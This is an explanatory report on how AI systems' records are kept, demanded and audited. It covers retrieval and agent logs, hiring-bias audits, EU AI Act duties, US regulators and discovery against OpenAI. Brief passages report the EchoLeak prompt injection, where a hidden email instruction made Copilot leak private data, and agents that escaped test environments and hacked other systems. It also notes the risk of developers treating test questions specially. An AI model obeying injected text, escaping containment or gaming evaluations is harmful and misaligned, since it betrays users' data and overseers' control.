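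Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the Character.ai platform, including its AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer and says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also promises that the buyer will maintain its privacy standards. The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the sale is expected to close around the end of the month.

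If the sale goes through, an investigator who wants an adult user's chats will have to deal with a new owner that had nothing to do with the original conversations. That owner may have different retention rules and may know less about how the logs were made. The risk scores will be especially important because they could show which users Character.AI considered at risk and when.

The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. This addresses one of the strongest objections to the sale, although a child who gave a false age at sign-up might still count as an adult. Character.AI has faced allegations that its chatbots encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with minors, and the minors' chats are the records most likely to prove or disprove those allegations. The company's announcement doesn't specify who will hold those chats after the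 sale, or for how long.

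## Retrieval data and agent records held by customers

An inference log might show that the insurer's chatbot told the customer her policy covered a burst pipe, but it may not show why. For that, an auditor would need the documents the chatbot looked up and, if it was acting as an agent, a record of what it did. The deployer or a software company working for it usually has these.

### How retrieval works

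Retrieval lets a model answer from documents that its developer never trained it on. For the insurer, it would work like this:

1. The insurer's software splits its policy documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stores the embeddings in an index. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.
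3. When the customer asks her question, the software converts that into an embedding too. It then finds the passages with the closest numbers, leaving out any that she has no permission to see.
4. It adds the best few passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them.

The model's answer can change whenever the index does, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose the software always passes the model the three best matches, and the third is an exclusion for homes left empty for more than 30 days. Then someone adds a blog post about frozen pipes, which ranks second and pushes the exclusion down to fourth. The model no longer receives the exclusion, so people with empty homes may start getting the answer that they are covered, although nobody has edited the policy.

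A change in how the software splits documents can have the same effect. The model gets both the cover and the exclusion when they are in one passage, but if an update puts them in separate passages, it may get only the cover.

### What it takes to reproduce an answer

An auditor who wants to reproduce an answer needs:

- the version of the index, including the rules for splitting documents and the model that made the embeddings
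- the passages that the search returned, in order
- the user's permissions at the time
- the system prompt
- the exact version of the model
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices)

The retrieved passages show the text the model was given. If they don't include the exclusion, the auditor needs the index, which holds everything that could have been retrieved, to find out whether the exclusion ranked fourth or was missing altogether. Saving the passages takes little storage, but saving a copy of the whole index after every edit takes a lot, so a company might instead keep dated versions of its documents and rebuild the index when someone needs it. This only works if the old embedding model is still available.

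Permissions are easy to overlook. An auditor who logs in as an administrator might retrieve internal guidance for claims staff that the customer's search would have skipped, and so get a different answer.

System prompts can change overnight. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Someone who tested Grok with a later prompt could have missed the problem.

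The model may still vary its wording or conclusion, so one rerun proves little. The auditor can run the reconstructed prompt 100 times and count how often the wrong answer appears. The customer was unlucky if it appears twice, but if it appears 90 times, the insurer has probably misinformed many other people.

### A refund that the agent should have paid

Suppose an online shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer orders boots on 1 March, receives them on 20 March and asks for her money back on 10 April. She is entitled to a refund because 21 days have passed since delivery, but the shop's customer-service agent counts 40 days from the order date and refuses.

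A software vendor built the agent and runs it for the shop, using a model rented from a cloud company. The agent can look up orders in the shop's system and delivery dates on the courier's tracking service. The agent might have made the mistake for several reasons. The search may have returned an old policy that counted from the order date, or the tracking service may have failed, leaving the agent with only the order date. Someone at the shop may have given it the wrong instruction. Or the model may have had the right policy and dates and still got the answer wrong.

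Here are the records an investigator would want, and what would be lost if each one were missing while the others survived.

| Record | Usual holder | Question nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Shop; vendor; customer, if she saved a copy | What did the customer ask, and what did the agent tell her? |
| The shop's order record as it stood on 10 April | Shop | Did the agent have the correct order details to work from? |
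| The system prompt in force that day | Shop or vendor | Did someone tell the agent to count from the order date? |
| The retrieved passages | Vendor | Which version of the refund policy did the model receive? |
| The index and the permissions on it | Vendor; the shop has the original documents | Why did the search miss the current policy? |
| The agent's calls to other software and the replies | Vendor | Did the agent ask for the delivery date, and did it get one? |
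| The courier's own log | Courier | Did the courier's service fail, or did the vendor's software lose its reply? |
| The version of the vendor's software and its change log | Vendor | Did a recent update cut off part of the policy or the reply? |
| The model's reasoning | Cloud company or developer, if anyone kept it | Did the model consider the delivery date before it refused? |
| The model version and sampling settings | Cloud company for the version; vendor for the settings | Would the same input lead to the same refusal again? |
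| The weights and training records | Developer | Did training make the model prone to this mistake? |

Some of these records overlap. A log of the model's full input would contain the system prompt, the passages and the courier's reply, so it could replace several other records if they were lost. If the vendor deleted the passages but kept the index, an investigator could repeat the search with the customer's permissions and make a good guess at which passages the model received.

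Only the courier's log could show that the courier had sent the date. The vendor's log might show an empty reply, but the vendor would have a strong incentive to blame the courier. The courier has no contract with the customer who lost her refund and may have none with the vendor.

An employee can check the delivery date and pay the customer without most of these records. The rest matter for finding out how many other people the agent has wrongly refused and who has to fix the problem.

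### Proposals for agent records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. These logs could also record each use of an outside tool and its result. The paper suggests that both the deployer and the tool's provider could keep them. In the refund case, the vendor and the courier would each have a record of the same lookup. The deployer's log may be more useful for understanding how the tool affected the agent, and the provider's for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Investigators could also combine logs to study incidents that involve several agents.

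*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training and the system prompt), contextual factors (such as an unavailable tool) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a policy), and matches each cause to the records that could confirm it. In one example, which resembles the refund case, a support agent usually looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but gives generic advice when limits on the number of lookups prevent this. An investigator who had only the conversation might blame the model rather than the lookup limits.

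The proposal also separates what companies should report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it. An incident report would include a redacted log, the settings and a description of each tool. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, any error codes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The state matters because a log of an agent's actions may not show what state the tools were in when the agent started. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that someone had agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

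*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests a default retention period to limit the cost and privacy risks of complete logs, which companies would extend if an investigation begins. It suggests longer periods for riskier work, such as financial decisions or online purchases. The paper acknowledges that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggests limiting which customers can have it.

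EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how much can remain unknown without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from public information whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. They also can't judge how well the fix works. Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs.

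### Standards for AI logs

Even if every company in the refund case kept logs, an investigator might struggle to match them up. Standards bodies are working on this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, covers what to log, when to log and who should have access. Companies would have to document how they decide which events to record. Entries should have timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order the events happened.

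The draft leaves companies to choose which events to log according to risk, and it lists the use of "stored or external data" only as an optional log entry. A shop that considers refunds low-risk might therefore decide not to save retrieved passages. The draft offers a sample data format but does not require any particular one, so the vendor's and courier's logs could both follow the standard and still be hard to combine.

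According to a summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, the draft calls for detailed records of errors, including the failed operation, any retries and what the system did instead. These records would help if the courier's service had gone down, but they would help less if the search had returned an old policy, because the software would not have registered an error. According to the summary, a third party can see the logs only if it has permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't give an auditor any right to the logs.

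A related European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets a clearer goal for logs. They should let an authority or the system's provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Those checks would not explain why an agent refused a particular refund, because an agent could pass both and still get the date wrong. For hazards that could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which is more useful than requiring a fixed number of days.

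In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither standard was finished. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one was out for comment. Both are meant to support the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, but those rules probably don't cover a shop's refund agent.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City already requires audits that depend on records split between companies. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer must ensure a tool has been audited for bias before using it. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The tool's vendor has no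 duties under the law.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a lower ratio.

The calculations are easy, but auditors had trouble getting the data. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews, held between July 2023 and January 2024, with 17 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The law put the duty on employers, so employers and their auditors had to persuade vendors to hand over data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and non-disclosure agreements were also an obstacle. One auditor had to be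 "kind of aggressive" and said that "our only adversarial or third party was the vendor".

Employers' own records had gaps too. Some hadn't collected data on ethnicity or gender and thought that this made bias impossible. One client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the US population is.

A hiring tool may use one company's software to read résumés and another's to rank them. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may also control applicant data that an audit needs, with no obligation to share it. They argue that even if all the companies cooperated, none of them could see enough to audit the whole system.

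*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results", though the auditor said they would never do so.

Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits, five of them from vendors that the law didn't cover. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counts 116 audits in 44 reports collected by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Neither count shows how many employers broke the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

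The published audits often contained little information about the employer that posted them. DCWP allows auditors to use records from several employers that have the same tool, or test data if there aren't enough real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used real records and 16% used test data, which in one case was randomly generated scores. The source was unclear in the rest. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the real data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

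Missing data could also change the results. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that, besides the 100 women above, another 50 applicants hadn't given their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this wherever they knew how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They considered this worst case unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

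The audits were hard to preserve. Some employers and auditors overwrote each audit by posting the next one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had checked their data, and they had to drop it because they hadn't saved a proper copy. Even when they had audits of the same tool from two different years, they often had no version number to show whether the tool had changed.

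Better access would not have solved every problem with the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Anyone could read these documents, so the difference came from how carefully each agency read them. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached DCWP.

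DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Among other changes, the department promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration can show how a tool works now, but the city would still need records from the employer and the vendor to find out how the tool treated last year's applicants.

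## Legal duties to keep records and regulators' powers to demand them

New York City made employers responsible for auditing their hiring software but gave them no way to make vendors hand over the data. A law can go further by requiring a company to create and keep a record, letting a regulator demand that record, or letting a regulator test the model directly. The first two are most useful together, because outsiders can't use logs that the company has lawfully deleted or that they have no right to see. A test works even if the company kept no records, but it shows only what the model does now.

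The EU's AI Act contains all three tools, but they apply to different companies and take effect on different dates. The United States has few rules on what records AI companies must keep, so its regulators mostly depend on whatever exists when they ask.

### Which systems must keep logs

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or prices life insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about home insurance probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's log rules would not stop the insurer from deleting a customer's conversation about a burst pipe on the day it took place.

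Suppose instead that an employer buys a CV-screening tool from a vendor that built it on a model rented from a cloud company. Under the Act, the vendor is the tool's provider and the employer is its deployer. The company that trained the model has separate duties.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain, so the vendor of a hiring system, for example, has to decide whether to record the full CV, the prompt or the model version.

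The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These systems must at least log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match. An auditor could therefore investigate why the system mistook someone for a suspect, but might have no record of the input if the system failed to recognise an actual suspect.

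*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs also miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as confusion over who was responsible for a decision. The screening tool's log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether she read the application or had the authority to overrule the tool.

### Logs that neither company controls

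Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 (on the European Commission's site) gives deployers the same duty. Banks and insurers keep their logs under financial services law. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

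Suppose the screening tool saves its scores on the vendor's server and sends a record of each decision to the employer, while the cloud company keeps the prompts and answers for 30 days. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control. If neither can retrieve the cloud company's copy or have it stored for longer, neither has a duty to keep it. The cloud company is not the tool's provider or deployer, so these articles don't stop it from deleting the prompts on day 31. An applicant who complains in the third month could learn her score but not the text the model was given to produce it.

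A regulator might answer that the vendor could have taken control of the logs by switching on logging in its own cloud account, as Bedrock customers can. This is a fair argument, because Article 12 requires the vendor to build a system that can log. But the Act doesn't define control, and being able to create a log is not obviously the same as controlling a log that nobody created. Courts have had no chance to settle this because the duties don't apply yet.

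The vendor could also solve the problem by contract. The Act already required suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The rule doesn't mention logs by name, and a small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large cloud company. Still, a vendor whose contract doesn't cover logs will find it harder to blame someone else for missing records.

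Companies can also lose track of logs they do control. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus, which became law in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them.

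| Record | Who has to keep it | For how long | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, subject to other laws | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | The same dates |
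| Documentation of a general-purpose model | The model's developer | The Act requires an up-to-date version; the Code of Practice adds ten years for old versions | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones |

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the ten-year rule. The technical documentation has to describe the training data and include dated, signed test reports, but it doesn't have to include the training data itself or the weights. An auditor might still be able to read how the vendor tested the tool nine years after an applicant's rejection, long after the record of how the tool assessed her was gone.

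Many existing systems may never have to meet the log rules. If a vendor puts its screening tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the vendor later makes significant changes to the design. The vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For private employers, whether an older tool is covered will depend largely on which updates count as significant, and vendors will have a reason to describe theirs as minor.

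### What developers of general-purpose models must document

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT-6, to document how it trained and tested the model, including where the data came from and how it was filtered, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Article 53 doesn't require any developer to keep the training data itself, old checkpoints or inference logs.

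The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits developers that sign its transparency chapter to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release. These versions would help an auditor find out what a company believed about a model when it released it. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company can comply with the AI Act in other ways, so a refusal to sign doesn't mean that it keeps no records.

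### Demanding records and testing models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request a developer's official documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include test results, training data or transcripts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

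But the Commission can use Article 91 only against a model's developer. AWS hosts Claude on Bedrock but didn't develop it, so the Commission couldn't use Article 91 to get the Bedrock logs.

Under *Article 92*, also on the European Commission's site, the AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself. It can do so if the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how this works:

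1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and volume for queries.
2. The developer provides access without restrictions that would seriously hamper the test. This can include the weights, the source code, the servers and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.
3. The Commission, or independent experts acting for it, runs the evaluation.
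4. If the results suggest a breach, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to respond.

On paper, this is much deeper access than auditors usually get. The rule on query volume also helps, since some audits need many queries more than they need access to the model's internals.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. This makes it harder for the developer to recognise the test questions and give them special treatment, but it may also leave the Commission with the only full record of the test. A developer that disputes the results would have to rely on the Commission's file. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read that file under confidentiality terms, but they have no right to the Commission's internal documents.

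The Commission must consider the experts' independence, including any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have recently worked with the companies that make them.

Commercial API logs are usually kept for 30 days, but the Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 contains an express power to stop a developer from deleting records while the Commission decides what to ask for.

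### Powers over finished AI systems

Different powers apply to the products that companies build with models. For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. The office would therefore oversee ChatGPT and claude.ai, while the CV vendor would answer to a national authority. The office also oversees AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

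For the systems it oversees, the office can enter business premises in the EU, and copy and seal records during an inspection. It can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. A national authority that suspects one of these systems breaks the rules must ask the office to look into it, and the office can take up to four months to say whether it will act. Without a retention order, logs kept for only 30 days could be deleted three months before the office replies. The office appears able to issue the order immediately, without opening a formal investigation.

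The office can begin with a "simple request". A company doesn't have to answer it, but can be fined for giving a false answer. If the office issues a formal decision instead, the company must reply, and can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it does.

### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing.

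They have some support in the text. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception arguably does not apply to an agent that escapes from a laboratory, because nobody meant to test it in the real world.

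However, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange to impose that duty and then exempt everything that happens during development. A narrower reading of the exemption therefore seems better for a model that is later released, or for tests on one already on the market. If the company never releases the model, the exemption is a more serious obstacle, and the Commission might have no right to see the transcripts, even though the agent had damaged another company's systems.

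The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month.

### The order to keep Grok's records

The Commission had already used a retention order against an AI product under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. Later that month it opened a formal investigation.

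The Commission's retention order left the records with X, which had to hand them over only if the Commission asked. The order couldn't bring back logs that X had already deleted. But it covered material that a company might never publish, such as internal messages about known problems, and the Commission could issue it before knowing exactly which documents mattered.

The power that lawmakers gave the AI Office six months later closely resembles this one. But according to the preamble to the Omnibus, authorities can use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission would probably have to request Grok's records again before using them to enforce the AI Act's new ban on "nudification" systems.

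### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most computationally demanding models. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a safety framework. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years.

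This rule is useful to auditors because a redaction in a published report is evidence that an unredacted version exists. But it covers only what the developer wrote and then removed, not an embarrassing test result left out of the first draft. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to keep inference logs, weights or training data. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the office won't normally see the underlying tests.

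The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with terms modelled on California's SB 53 and removed this duty. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Faster reports give investigators who follow them up a better chance of obtaining short-lived logs.

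The federal government opposes much of this legislation. The Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes President Trump's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain records without a special AI law because it has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, which include breaking promises to customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

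Documents like these could show whether a company kept its public promises. If it promised to delete conversations after 30 days, for example, the FTC could check the company's deletion records. Testimony helps when nobody wrote a decision down. The FTC can also ask a federal court to enforce its demands, but neither the FTC nor the court can recover a log the company never made.

### The Justice Department's test for AI records

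On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave federal prosecutors new guidance on judging companies' compliance programmes. It applies to any company that develops, deploys or uses AI, which the Department of Justice (2026) now calls "Super Intelligence". Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places an order overnight. If the deal led to a criminal investigation, prosecutors would ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions people gave, the decisions they made, the warnings they received and the actions the agent took. They would also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct the agent's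 actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

The shop with the refund agent would struggle with this because other companies hold most of the records. It could do well only if it had arranged access in advance.

The memo also tells prosecutors to consider whether zero data retention was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. Keeping no record of what an AI system did is harder to justify for an agent that can move money than for a tool that writes birthday messages to staff. A company can often have OpenAI or Anthropic retain none of its data and still give prosecutors a reliable account from its own log.

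Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal duty and doesn't require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". Unexpected behaviour by an AI system isn't a crime in itself, and poor controls usually don't prove criminal intent. A company without logs therefore doesn't violate the guidance, but it may have a weaker case for leniency. That could encourage logging at companies that neither SB 53 nor the EU's log rules cover, although prosecutors have had no time to apply the guidance.

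Prosecutors may also ask a cloud provider's customer for records before they ask the provider. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies* (2017) describes guidance that told them to do this when a business stored its data in the cloud. If prosecutors still follow it, a business can't rely on its cloud provider to handle the first request.

### When privacy law requires deletion

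The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for at least six months, while European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Lawmakers largely settled this conflict in favour of privacy. The log duties apply unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Omnibus confirms that the Act doesn't affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), apart from limited exceptions.

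A company can't use the GDPR as a reason to delete everything. A legal duty to keep a record is a lawful reason to keep it, and the right to erasure doesn't apply where a company needs the data to meet such a duty or to deal with a legal claim. Deciding how much to record is harder. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, advises companies to log only what the purposes in Article 12 of the AI Act require and to replace names with codes where possible. Replacing names works well for a list of scores, but much less well for a CV or a conversation, which can identify someone even without a name.

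The conflict is sharpest in audits for bias. The vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity to test whether the screening tool disadvantages an ethnic group. The Omnibus allows companies to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary, but they can't give other parties access to it, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Under a strict reading, an outside auditor might be unable to repeat the test because the vendor has deleted the data or can't share it.

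The deletion rule has a good purpose, since a file of job applicants sorted by ethnicity would be dangerous if misused. The vendor can still keep its code, its method and the totals for each group. An auditor could use these to check the arithmetic, but not to check whether the vendor had put people in the right groups or left some out. A regulator could partly solve this by observing the test before the data must be deleted.

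Privacy may also complicate the Justice Department's new test. Robinson lists how retention choices made to comply with privacy laws will be treated as an issue to watch. A European hospital probably has good reasons for zero retention, but they would be more convincing if it could show what evidence it had kept in its own systems.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that regulators who demand weights, source code or training methods could expose their most valuable property. The risk is real, because leaked weights can't be recalled, and a regulator with access to several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies. An outside expert might also later work for a competitor.

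The Commission's rules address some of these concerns. Experts have to keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. The Commission can inspect weights on the developer's own servers, so it doesn't necessarily need a copy. Companies can mark material as confidential, but the Commission can make them justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If a company doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential.

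Confidentiality is a weak reason to keep a record from a regulator, though it is a good reason to limit who else sees it. Those limits make evidence harder for other people to get. The AI Office can use information from its investigations of AI systems only to enforce the AI Act, so an author whose book turned up in the training data couldn't expect the office to pass on evidence for her copyright case and would have to seek it through the courts.

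## What courts have ordered AI companies to preserve, produce and destroy

An author who thinks a developer trained a model on her book can sue and demand the evidence. In US lawsuits, this process is called discovery, and each side must hand over relevant evidence even if it hurts its own case.

Once a company should expect a lawsuit, it must preserve evidence and stop any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records. The other side can request whatever is in the company's "possession, custody or control", and can question a witness who answers for the company under oath. If the company loses data it should have kept, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can instruct the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to keep it from the other side.

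Judges also weigh the value of evidence against the time and money needed to produce it. In the copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations but refused to make The New York Times produce logs of its own use of AI. According to Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, the Times would have had to check over 80,000 entries for privileged material, which Wang estimated would take more than 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. She also found the logs irrelevant to the central issue.

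A protective order can limit who sees sensitive evidence, often to lawyers and their experts. Outsiders can therefore get deep access to a company's records through a lawsuit while the public learns little. In the OpenAI case, even the share of ChatGPT conversations that the company has deleted is blacked out in the public filings.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed, including the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. They wanted to know how much of their journalism OpenAI had used for training and how often ChatGPT repeats it. Searching the training data would show directly how much was used, whereas membership inference can only estimate the probability that a given article was included.

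At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. Instead, it offered the publishers a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where their lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers describe what followed in a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, so their account is partisan (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started.

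In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that this resulted from a change to the machine's setup that the Times had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage, but no actual data was lost and the Times only had to repeat its searches.

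These accounts disagree mostly about who was at fault. The training data survived, but the publishers lost work that had taken their experts days in a locked room. An auditor who works on a company's machines risks losing work in the same way, even if the company is honest, because the company holds the auditor's results as well as its own records.

The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They say that in June 2025 OpenAI produced results from its searches of the training data, nine months after telling the court it couldn't search the data efficiently.

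### The order to keep every conversation

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, and in January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was still deleting some. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had told it to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws protected users' right to request these deletions.

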